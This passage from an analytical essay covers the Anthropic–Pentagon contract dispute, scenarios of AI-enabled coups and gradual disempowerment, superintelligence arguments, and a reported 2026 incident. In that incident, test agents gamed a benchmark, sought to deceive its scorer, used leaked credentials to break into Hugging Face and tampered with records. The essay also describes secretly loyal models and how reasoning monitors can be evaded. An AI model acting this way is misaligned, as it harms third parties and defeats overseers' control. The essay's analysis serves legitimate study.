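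On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to The Vanguard USA, Anthropic argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026). That is hard to accept if the definition covers most companies that make language models. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction. News reports up to 4 December mention no decision. The ban on using Claude in work for the Pentagon remains in force despite Lin's ruling,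 because the government needed to win only one of the two cases.

### When privacy becomes a question of state power

The contract forbade using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance, which raise different moral questions. Amodei objected to lethal autonomous warfare mainly because Claude could not yet do it reliably. This is an argument about mistakes in war, where the principles of distinction and proportionality apply, and it would be much weaker if later models were reliable enough. The objection to mass surveillance grows stronger as models improve, because a better model lets a government learn more about everyone.

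Anthropic told the Pentagon that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" and that existing law had not been written for this. A rough calculation shows what it may have meant. If an analyst needs one working day to profile one person from phone locations, purchases and social media posts, profiling the roughly 260 million adults in the United States would take more than a million analysts a year. With analysts alone, even a government with lawful access to all these records could examine only a small share of the population. Software that reads the records removes this limit without any change in the law. A promise to keep to "all lawful uses" protects people only as far as the law does, and legislators may have left some practices legal because nobody could carry them out on a large scale.

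The usual questions of data ethics, such as whether a person consented and whether her data are correct, don't help much against mass surveillance. Citizens can't refuse the state as they might refuse a shop, and an accurate profile may do more harm than a mistaken one if the government wants to know who organises protests. People no official ever investigates may also stay away from a meeting, or avoid talking to a journalist, because the government could find out. Their loss is partly political, because a government that can follow all its opponents has an advantage over the people who are supposed to be able to vote it out. This raises the question of whether the government should have this power at all, as well as how it handles their data.

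Anthropic's terms forbade mass surveillance of Americans but allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence. This distinction is hard to justify if privacy is a right that everyone has equally, since a German or an Iranian would have as much of it as an American. The distinction makes more sense if the main worry is a government's power over its own citizens, though foreigners could still reasonably object to being left out.

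Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in court, shares the company's worry about surveillance but thinks a contract is the wrong place to deal with it. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, he argues that the company should not suffer for its refusal, and that people's exposure to surveillance should not depend on closed-door negotiations between the military and a supplier. He thinks Congress has neglected its duty to protect privacy by law.

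Contracts protect the public poorly. The parties can change the terms without telling anyone, and a citizen whom the Pentagon watched in breach of a contract probably could not sue over the breach. Anthropic could not easily have detected a breach either, because it does not see how the military uses Claude. If one supplier refuses the Pentagon's terms, another can accept them. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break, and the record in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California includes a press report that Amodei privately dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever company's model it used.

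But Congress has to pass such a law. Until it does, a supplier's terms may be the only restriction on uses that the law does not yet cover. Those terms are a poor substitute for legislation, but Anthropic's open refusal at least brought the gap to public attention.

### May a supplier limit what the military does?

Even if Congress settled the law on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon and Anthropic could still disagree about whether a supplier may restrict lawful military uses of its product. The Pentagon argues first that a commander who plans around a tool needs to know it will work. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas thought it reasonable to worry that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage". A contract can also be ambiguous, which is a problem if officers have to interpret it during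 an attack. Michael stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. Lin found no evidence that the company wanted any wider role in operations. Still, if Michael's account is right, officers could not have followed such a procedure during a missile attack.

The other argument is about accountability. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. It objects to a supplier taking on essential military work while keeping control over lawful uses of its technology. Voters can remove a president, but they have no say in who runs Anthropic. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*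 (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit majority similarly held that weighing the risks of military AI is up to the President and the Secretary of War. Anthropic would have little claim to govern the armed forces under Lazar's test of who has the authority to decide. Even people who approve of Anthropic's two limits might object to those set by a supplier with other opinions, which could forbid the use of its model to defend a particular ally.

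Anthropic denied that it wanted to govern anything. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The company had disclosed its terms before the agreement of July 2025, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier. Refusing to sell a product for some purpose does not normally give the seller authority over the customer. A maker may also know the weaknesses of its product better than a buyer does. This is a good reason for the limit on autonomous weapons but only part of the reason for the limit on surveillance. The surveillance limit also reflected Anthropic's opinion about the state of American law, a subject on which a technology company has no special authority.

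The accountability argument is stronger the harder it is for the Pentagon to replace Anthropic. Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power", but three days earlier he had told Amodei that he had many other vendors to choose from. A supplier that the customer can replace does not have a veto. If only one company could provide a good enough model, its terms would work much like regulations, and it would be fair to ask who had authorised it to write them. In 2026 the Pentagon was somewhere between these two situations. It had alternatives, but contractors had already built Claude into systems such as Maven, and the department gave itself 180 days to remove it.

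### May the government punish a supplier for refusing?

Both sides agreed that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. A plausible reason for going further, and excluding Claude from the systems that contractors build for the military, is that the Pentagon might otherwise be bound, through a subcontractor, by the same restrictions it had refused to accept directly. Lin replied that ordinary procurement rules already seemed to deal with risky subcontractors and that nobody had explained why those rules were inadequate.

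The wider measures are much harder to defend. Trump's order applied to agencies with no part in national security, and the housing finance regulator was among those that dropped Claude. Hegseth's boycott covered business unrelated to defence, and the government's lawyers conceded in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that no statute authorised the boycott. Losing the July 2025 agreement would have cost Anthropic at most $200 million. The company estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times as much. Anthropic made this estimate in its own lawsuit, but over a hundred business customers had contacted the company with doubts about working together.

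Anthropic also learned the reasons for its designation only after it had sued, and Lin found that Michael's memorandum rested on a misunderstanding of the technology that the company could have corrected. The D.C. Circuit majority thought prompt notice and a chance to object afterwards were enough. According to Anthropic's petition, the majority also considered any procedural failings harmless because an earlier hearing would not have changed the Secretary's decision. That may be true, but if the Secretary would not have listened, that is a reason to hold the hearing before someone more independent rather than skip it.

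Judge Henderson's dissent is mainly about the consequences for other contractors. She wrote that a contractor in Anthropic's position must now "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of large AI companies warned that it would discourage experts from discussing dangerous uses openly. Anthropic was able to fight two lawsuits at once and had plenty of other customers. A smaller supplier that depended on military contracts would probably accept the clause, and nobody outside the negotiations would learn that it had objected.

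## Two accounts of how AI could concentrate political power

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it had something the Pentagon needed. Governments depend on many people in the same way. Soldiers, tax inspectors and power station engineers can refuse an order, resign or go on strike, so a ruler has to keep enough of them willing to work. Two papers from 2025 argue that AI could end this dependence, and with it a check on power that can work even where the law does not. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a few people could use AI to seize a country. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people in general could lose their influence without anyone seizing power.

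### Why a coup needs cooperation

Between 1950 and 2010 there were more than 200 successful coups, but coups are rare in stable democracies. Forethought argues that people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has always limited what leaders can do. In August 1991, for example, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed after three days.

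One of Forethought's own examples is less clear. In 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned rather than comply, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line carried out the order. The refusals still mattered because they were public and helped turn opinion against Nixon, who left office ten months later.

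Coup leaders also don't need most of the army on their side. Forethought acknowledges that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when other units stayed out of the way. Plotters often achieve this by making their success look inevitable. The number of people who could resist a coup therefore protects a government more than the number of supporters the coup requires. AI might replace the supporters, and it might also replace, disable or mislead those who would otherwise resist.

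### Loyal machines, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

The argument concerns AI systems far more capable than those of 2025. They would surpass the best human experts at weapons design, hacking and political strategy, and could control robots that do a soldier's work. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of such a system, each working nearly five times as many hours as a person. Three features of this situation would make a coup easier.

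The most direct way AI could concentrate political power is through machines loyal to one leader. Suppose that tension with a rival country is rising and an army buys robots to replace some of its soldiers. The head of state insists that they obey him, as commander-in-chief. The engineers train them to follow both the law and his orders, but in their hurry never decide what a robot should do when the two conflict. Nobody has planned a coup, but if the head of state later gives an illegal order, some of the robots will carry it out where soldiers might have refused.

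An AI's loyalties could also be secret. The head of an AI company who had replaced most of the engineers with AI could tell those systems to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model would help to build its successor and pass the loyalty on, until a later version ran in ministries and weapons. Researchers have already built simple "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a particular cue appears. Forethought concedes that this kind of deception is still easy to discover and would be hard to plant in a leading model without colleagues noticing, but it worries about a company where those colleagues are also AI systems.

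Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to the strongest systems. A president with sole control of the best hacking tools could take over the army's robots without any officer's support. A company far ahead of its rivals could design drones and build them in automated factories, with no workers to notice or report it. This danger is greatest when one developer has a long lead, especially if the army buys most of its AI from that developer, much as many employers buy hiring software from one vendor.

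Forethought also describes a slower route, in which an elected leader removes the checks on his power one by one. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI officials, the leader could enforce every minor regulation against his opponents and leave his friends alone. This route is easier to believe because it requires much less advanced technology than a robot army.

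### The proposed safeguards

Forethought wants developers to train AI systems to follow the law, refuse to help plant hidden loyalties, and alert independent parties if someone asks for help with a coup. It wants armies to use systems from several developers and divide command of them, so that nobody controls enough to overthrow the government. A more speculative proposal is that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. Forethought also wants outside auditors to be able to examine a model's inner workings and training data, security rules to bind a company's most senior executives as well as its junior staff, and legislators from all the major parties to know what the strongest systems can do.

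Some experimental evidence supports giving auditors this access. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its internals or training data, failed. This is encouraging, but the experiment did not test the case Forethought fears, in which the people hiding the aim have far better technology than the auditors and are trying to defeat them.

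Telling machines to obey the law is hard because in a constitutional crisis officials disagree about what the law is. Forethought considers letting a committee decide, as courts do now, but warns that if every military machine obeyed the committee, the committee could stage a coup itself. Judges cannot do this at present because, like presidents, they depend on human cooperation. Soldiers and officials would ignore a supreme court that suddenly declared itself the government.

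If access to powerful AI systems were widespread, terrorists and hostile states could misuse some of them. Forethought therefore recommends sharing the dangerous ones only with several trusted bodies, such as auditors and different branches of government. A single national AI project might guard its models better and face less pressure to hurry, but it would also give fewer people control of the strongest systems. Forethought advises against such a project unless other risks make it necessary.

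The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested another of these safeguards. Forethought had recommended contracts that restrict how governments may use AI, partly because a government cannot change a supplier's terms by itself. That was correct, but the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic and turn to a competitor, so such a contract gives little protection unless several suppliers insist on similar limits.

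### How influence could fade without a coup

A country could adopt all these safeguards and still be vulnerable to the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe. In their account, economies, cultures and states serve human interests, however imperfectly, for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, buying and protesting, and these systems need people to run them. A company pays wages because it needs workers, and the state provides schools and hospitals partly because it needs healthy, educated taxpayers and recruits.

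If AI does a job better and more cheaply, an employer who keeps people in that job will tend to lose customers to one who does not. The same pressure applies to a ministry whose human staff are slower than another country's machines, or to a musician competing with endless free AI songs. *Position*, a version of the argument for the 2025 machine learning conference ICML, lists decision making and companionship among the roles people could lose. Each replacement may be sensible for whoever makes it, but together they could leave institutions needing very little from people, even if people still have votes and opinions.

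Losses in one area also make losses in others harder to reverse. Voters might ask the state to protect jobs, but companies that had automated would have more money for lobbying, and officials would rely on AI to assess the proposals. Kulveit and colleagues think that even if the machines never conspire or disobey, the process could end in a permanent, worldwide loss of human influence, which they class as an existential catastrophe.

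*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI dangers, includes a similar process called gradual loss of control. It classes this process as unintentional and as the work of many agents. In the pathway it models, AI takes over paid work until people cannot afford basic necessities, so much of the remedy is to meet those needs. This leaves out part of the problem, because a rich state could pay everyone a comfortable income and still stop taking their views into account.

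### A state that no longer lives on wages

Tax revenue shows how this might happen. Suppose a country produces 100 units of income a year, half of it wages and half profits and other income from property. The state taxes wages at 40 per cent and the rest at 20 per cent, so it collects 20 units from wages and 10 from other income. Workers provide two thirds of its revenue. If a strike or emigration reduces wages by a tenth, the state loses 2 of its 30 units, or nearly 7 per cent of its revenue.

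Now suppose that AI doubles the country's income to 200 while wages fall to 10. At the same tax rates, the state collects 4 units from wages and 38 from the rest. Its revenue has risen from 30 units to 42, but less than a tenth of that comes from workers. If wages then fall by another 10 per cent, the state loses only about 1 per cent of its revenue. A finance minister now has a strong reason to fund a data centre over a school. Worse schools make people less employable, so the state depends even less on their taxes.

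Countries that depend on oil are the nearest real comparison for both papers' arguments. Forethought cites research on the "resource curse", which is that governments tend to become less accountable to citizens when they get their money from natural resources. Michael Ross's review *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (2015) found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. It is less clear that oil turns democracies into dictatorships. Norway had been a democracy for decades before it found oil, and has remained one.

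Other political scientists doubt the general claim. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods, some from 1800, and found that relying on oil and minerals did not promote dictatorship. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil began to hinder democracy only after the 1970s, when governments took over income that foreign companies had kept.

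If Andersen and Ross are right, whether governments or companies gain power depends largely on who receives the profits from AI. A government that taxed those profits heavily might come to resemble an oil state. One that could not tax them would depend on the companies instead, and most countries have no leading AI company to tax. Workers would not regain their bargaining power in either case.

The comparison is also imperfect because even very wealthy oil states need to employ people to patrol streets, teach children and process visas. AI might do much of this work, so it could affect accountability more than oil does. On the other hand, oil was often discovered in countries with weak institutions, whereas many of the countries that adopt AI first have long-established courts and elections. Norway's experience with oil gives some reason to think that such institutions can survive a change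 in the source of government revenue.

### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. Jedlička argues that people would notice what was happening, disagree about it and organise. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded protection from AI, and activists have held hunger strikes and tried to corrupt the data used to train models. Jedlička expects more such resistance, because many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better able to organise than the Luddites were.

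This is a serious gap in any forecast that AI will spread without opposition. But the machine-breakers had little lasting effect, as Jedlička accepts, and workers later won more through unions and the vote. A strike is powerful because the employer needs the strikers back. The screenwriters won limits on AI while studios still needed writers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the same strike would achieve much less once studios no longer needed them.

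Timing is therefore central to the disagreement. People who resist while their work is still valuable could secure laws, ownership rights or protected jobs that outlast their bargaining power. If they wait, they might have only their numbers left, which matter less against automated police. Jedlička criticises Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that AI-equipped security forces would contain a revolt. This assumption is the main place where the gradual disempowerment account relies on the same mechanism as AI-enabled coups, in which AI replaces soldiers and police who might refuse to shoot.

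Jedlička also doubts that the decline would be the same everywhere. The European Union may cope better with job losses because it protects workers more strongly, and the Chinese Communist Party can closely control how companies use AI. But the Chinese example shows only that a government might keep control of AI, which would not help citizens who have little control over their government.

### Would handing over power be bad?

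Other critics accept that people may hand many decisions to AI, but question whether this would be a catastrophe. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that human rulers are often selfish and incompetent. If AI systems are aligned, meaning they reliably pursue what people want, they might govern better, and refusing to use them could be a grave mistake. People already accept less direct control for better results when they follow a doctor's advice.

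The difficulty is that companies and governments will build and use most of these systems, so a perfectly obedient system may advance a company's interests at the expense of its customers, or a ministry's at the expense of citizens. Patients can also change doctors, whereas a population that could never take its power back would have to rely on the goodwill of whoever, or whatever, held it. So Lazar's point that good decisions do not by themselves give anyone the right to rule applies here too.

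A more practical suggestion is that everyone could live on shares in AI companies, or on taxes the state collects from them. This would deal with poverty for as long as the income lasted. But shares and benefits are legal claims, and a government can change the law. People who had nothing the state needed would have to trust it to keep paying. Some of the most valuable companies might also stay private, so ordinary investors could not buy their shares.

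*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also includes a guess that this kind of outcome is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. No data could support so exact a ratio, but the ranking is reasonable because shareholders, directors and ministers have strong incentives to keep control of their organisations, and could use AI advisers to monitor them. At least some people would then probably stay in charge. This is a strong objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, but most people would lose their influence either way.

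### What would count against each account

History supports the claim that rulers have needed other people's cooperation, and laboratory work shows that a model can hide an aim. The rest of the case for AI-enabled coups consists of scenarios, which can show that events are possible but not how likely they are. Forethought calls the risk "alarmingly high". The risk would look considerably lower if auditors could reliably find hidden loyalties even in models more advanced than the auditors' own, if armies kept people in command of small units, or if several independent developers stayed close in ability.

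Evidence against gradual disempowerment would take longer to collect. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence on the economy, culture and the state, and one could begin with the share of income that goes to workers. If AI did much more work while that share held steady, an important part of the argument would fail. The argument would also be weaker if governments came to depend less on taxing wages but still changed their policies when voters' views changed.

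Pensioners may be a partial counterexample. Most no longer work, yet democracies spend heavily on them and politicians are afraid to offend them. This shows that the vote can protect people whose labour nobody needs. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners have working children and live in states that still depend on the population as a whole, so their case doesn't show what would happen if hardly anyone were needed. They may be right, but then no existing society can provide a full test.

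### No bias, breach or escape required

A loyal robot army would be wrong because one person would command it without any right to rule, even if it treated every ethnic group alike, kept its data secure and did exactly as its commander ordered. Checks for bias and privacy violations would not detect this problem. In gradual disempowerment, there may not even be a person to accuse, because each employer and ministry that replaced its staff with AI might have broken no rule and deceived nobody.

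Both accounts still overlap with data ethics in places. A leader who wants to use minor laws against opponents has to know who they are and what they have done, so restrictions on surveillance would make this harder. Bias in AI systems could determine which groups lose their jobs and political influence first. A right to an explanation might help citizens notice that officials had stopped making decisions themselves, though it would not make the officials start making them again.

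Autonomous weapons pose a different danger in a coup than in a war. The Geneva rules on distinction and proportionality protect civilians during a war, but a weapon that complied with them abroad could still help overthrow the government at home. Even an army that met every condition in Arkin's proposal would need additional limits on who could command its machines.

Neither account depends on a superintelligence escaping control, although Forethought assumes systems that surpass human experts in several fields. These systems would be useful to a coup leader because they obey, but he would have to take their obedience on trust. He would have replaced the officers and engineers who could have checked whether the systems had aims of their own. Forethought warns that systems with such aims might help him into power and then take it from him.

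## The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and the argument about superintelligence

Forethought's warning about systems with aims of their own is a version of an older fear, that people will build something more intelligent than themselves and be unable to control it. For decades, the case for this fear consisted of reasoning about machines that nobody had built. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent here is a copy of a language model that works through a task by running commands on a computer. The break-in provides evidence about some steps of the argument, but it cannot settle it, because these agents were far from superintelligent.

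### The argument in five steps

Good's idea of machines that design better machines comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which he wrote in 1965. His opening sentence claims that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he hardly meant the article as a warning. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned the idea into a numbered argument. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, added two claims about what such a machine would aim at. Together they give the following argument:

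1. People will build AI as intelligent as an average person, and soon afterwards AI more intelligent than anyone.
2. That AI will design better AI, which will design better AI again, until there is superintelligence.
3. A superintelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake.
4. Almost any final goal gives it reason to keep running, to keep that goal, and to acquire resources.
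5. If it then comes into conflict with people, they will be unable to stop it.

If all five are true, a superintelligence with the wrong goal is an existential risk. The usual example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns the whole world, including people, into paperclips.

In the first two steps of his argument, Chalmers expects human-level AI within centuries and each later stage within decades, unless something prevents people or machines from using their abilities. That could be a disaster, a lack of interest, or a deliberate decision to stop, so a successful ban on superintelligence would not refute his argument.

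Chalmers expects human-level AI mainly because he thinks the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Critics such as John Searle reply that a perfect simulation of a brain might still understand nothing. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, which is enough for assessing danger because a machine could design a weapon without understanding anything.

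### Would intelligence keep growing?

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the growth that the second step assumes. Suppose each machine designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, on some agreed scale. After 25 generations, the latest machine would be nearly 11 times as intelligent as the original. But if each gain is half the previous one (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5), the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent, however many generations follow. Machines that improve machines therefore produce an explosion only if each improvement also makes the next one easy enough.

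Thorstad thinks that research usually gets harder instead. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Slow stages also limit the gains from speeding up the others. If making chips and running experiments take up a fifth of the time needed for each new generation of AI, then even designers who worked infinitely fast could make the cycle only five times faster.

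Supporters can reply that chips kept improving anyway because the industry hired more researchers, and that adding AI researchers would be much easier than adding human ones. Chalmers adds that small differences between designers can produce large differences in what they design. Nobody has measured these effects well enough to say which is stronger.

Thorstad's objection works best against predictions of sudden change. In 1996 Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers doubling their own speed after two years, then after one more year, then after six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, when the speed would become infinite. Chalmers accepts that this is physically impossible, but thinks human brains are probably nowhere near the physical limits. If growth stopped well above human ability, people would have had more time to prepare, but they would still have to answer the argument's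 last three steps.

### Can a very intelligent machine have a foolish goal?

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A machine could have this skill and use it to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He calls the third step the orthogonality thesis because intelligence and goals can vary independently, like two axes at right angles.

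Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept this but object that the meaning of "intelligence" changes partway through the argument. Instrumental intelligence, the skill Bostrom describes, can serve any goal. The superintelligence that escapes human control is supposed to have general intelligence, which includes everything people can do. People can reflect on their goals and give up bad ones, so a general intelligence could presumably question whether paperclips are worth making. A purely instrumental intelligence could not, but Müller and Cannon doubt that it would be an existential risk. Programs already play chess and Go far better than anyone, and their calculations cover only the board.

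The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough throughout the argument. The paperclip machine can reflect on its goal, but it needs a standard to judge it by, and its only standard is the number of paperclips. By that standard, switching to protecting ecosystems would usually be a mistake. The machine might switch if a stronger one threatened to destroy every paperclip otherwise, but it would then be changing its goal to save paperclips. Häggström leaves open whether there are objective moral truths that would motivate any mind that understood them. Bostrom had already suggested that a machine could plan superbly and still lack the ability to grasp such truths.

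Häggström is right that reflection need not lead to kindness, but he describes a machine with one fixed goal, and companies may not build machines like that. A language model trained on human writing may instead have several conflicting tendencies. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes writers for defending the claim that hostile AI is possible and then relying on the much stronger claim that it is likely. Bostrom's thesis is only about what is possible. Judging how likely hostile AI is requires evidence about the goals that training produces.

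His other claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is also more modest than popular versions of it. Even a machine that places no value on its own survival has a reason to keep running if its goal lies in the future, and money or computing power would help with most goals. But he applies the thesis only to many agents in many situations, not to all. A system with a small task and a short deadline would seem to have little reason to collect power. Müller and Cannon ask how a chess program would even begin to look outside its task, and it is fair to ask the same about such a system.

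### What OpenAI's agents did

OpenAI's agents had a small task of this kind. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and bring back a secret code. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without the internet. To see what its models could do, it left off many of the safeguards it uses for customers. The fullest accounts of what followed are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and an outside investigation by the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and two staff members of METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems.

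Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. Many of the agents had impossible tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident.

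On 8 July, an agent stuck on one of them left a request for help on a shared internal service, where other agents could find it. More than 50 agents were exchanging messages within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. One agent with a large computing budget became a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the secret codes without solving the tasks. But some had read a published description of the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes. They looked for ways to deceive it, and searched Hugging Face's systems for clues to how it worked. On 10 July one agent found working login details for Hugging Face that people had left on the public internet. Over the next two days, agents took control of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private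 data. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how agents had obtained the codes, so the attack could not have improved their results.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not notice anything until the 19th, when a security alert led it to agents that had gained full control of one of its research clusters. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI learned it was responsible for the attack when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen login details and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

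The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and some of it concerned right and wrong. One noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but continued. Of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. A few refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical", and some took steps to stop others from copying private data.

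These accounts are detailed but not final. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers to the test, whereas Wijk and colleagues found that most were trying to learn how the scorer worked. The three investigators had only six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 records of agents' work, most of them very long. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They warn that it made mistakes and may have described the agents too charitably, and they cannot rule out that it misled them.

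### An ordinary security failure?

Much of OpenAI's evidence supports a mundane explanation, that the tests lacked important safeguards. OpenAI's system for monitoring what agents write in their reasoning was not running on these tests. When the company later applied its current system to the records, it found that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. The instructions and controls of the ordinary ChatGPT product could also make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test.

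A sceptical essay in the Breakthrough Journal, by two writers known for their work on environmental policy, finds no sign that the agents acted of their own volition. According to the essay, the models learned to cheat because undetected cheating was rewarded during training, and OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks, enormous computing budgets and a badly secured environment. OpenAI's own analysis is consistent with this account of the training, during which attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system became more frequent.

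On this reading, the break-in requires no new theory of responsibility. Sparrow's responsibility gap does not arise, because people at OpenAI chose the test, turned off the safeguards and could have foreseen trouble. Hugging Face can demand compensation from OpenAI, much as it could if OpenAI's employees had caused the damage through carelessness.

But OpenAI had already found misuse of the same internal service, rebuilt it, and removed the known routes. Agents found new ones on the day the rebuilding ended. The *Journal* compares such tests to flights of prototype aircraft, which engineers push to extremes to learn how they fail. The comparison is less reassuring because this failure spread beyond the test environment.

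The *Journal* also calls misalignment incoherent because people apply the term both to models that follow harmful instructions and to models that ignore instructions. These are different problems, but that doesn't make either one unreal. In this case, the agents had instructions to use only one particular weakness, and several wrote that they were going beyond their task.

### A failure of corporate governance?

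Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses more on what people at the company knew. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet. When the internal service broke down in early July, the managers who dealt with it did not know how significant this was. They had the service rebuilt, which happened to delete the messages, and the tests resumed. Many industrial accidents have a similar history, in which people without the power to stop the work see a warning that those in charge do not understand.

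This reading explains why the agents had a second chance. It also raises Lazar's question of who has the authority to decide. OpenAI exposed another company to a risk that company had never accepted, and no outsider had to approve the test. OpenAI has since written rules about who may stop a run and who may restart it. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These rules are sensible, but OpenAI can change them.

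The outside investigation had the same weakness. OpenAI set the dates it covered, could remove confidential information from the report, and agreed to seven questions that left out its safeguards and its own response. The investigators took no payment and say they noted any other important removals by OpenAI. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* still wanted investigators to have the kind of access that American investigators have after a plane crash, by law if necessary. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has also asked for deeper inquiries into whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would work.

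Better management would probably have stopped this attack, but it would not have changed what the models were inclined to do. It can control models only while people can see what they are doing. OpenAI's monitoring depends on models writing down their plans. In July the agents tampered with records of their actions but, as far as the investigators could tell, did not try to disguise their reasoning. If a company's models did disguise their reasoning, the company could follow all the new rules and still receive no alert.

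### Early evidence of loss of control?

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, fears it might be the last one we get.

The best evidence for this reading concerns the fourth step of the argument. The agents had a narrow and rather pointless goal, to pass a test, but they pursued it by collecting login details, administrator rights and computing power, which would be useful for almost any goal. Some stopped working on their own tasks to gather these resources for the group. This is close to what Bostrom predicted in 2012, and it partly answers Müller and Cannon's question about the chess program. A system begins to look outside its task when it cannot succeed within the task's limits and its tools give it more access than its designers realise.

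Bostrom's prediction of self-preservation fits less neatly, because some agents deliberately ended their own runs, giving up their chance of passing, to send the others information about the scorer. He had allowed for this, arguing that software that is easy to copy may have little reason to protect any one copy as long as its goal survives. But if agents preserving themselves and agents ending their own runs both count in favour of the thesis, observing either is weak evidence for it.

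The incident also bears on the dispute about ethical reflection. Müller and Cannon had listed the possibility that a machine reflects on its goals and revises them, but does not act on the revision. Häggström dismissed this as a contradiction, because a machine's goal is simply whatever it acts to achieve. Judging by what it wrote, the agent that called the attack unauthorised and carried on did something similar to what Müller and Cannon described. Häggström could say that its real goal was to pass the test, whatever it wrote. Being able to state a moral objection did not stop most of the agents, though it seems to have stopped a few.

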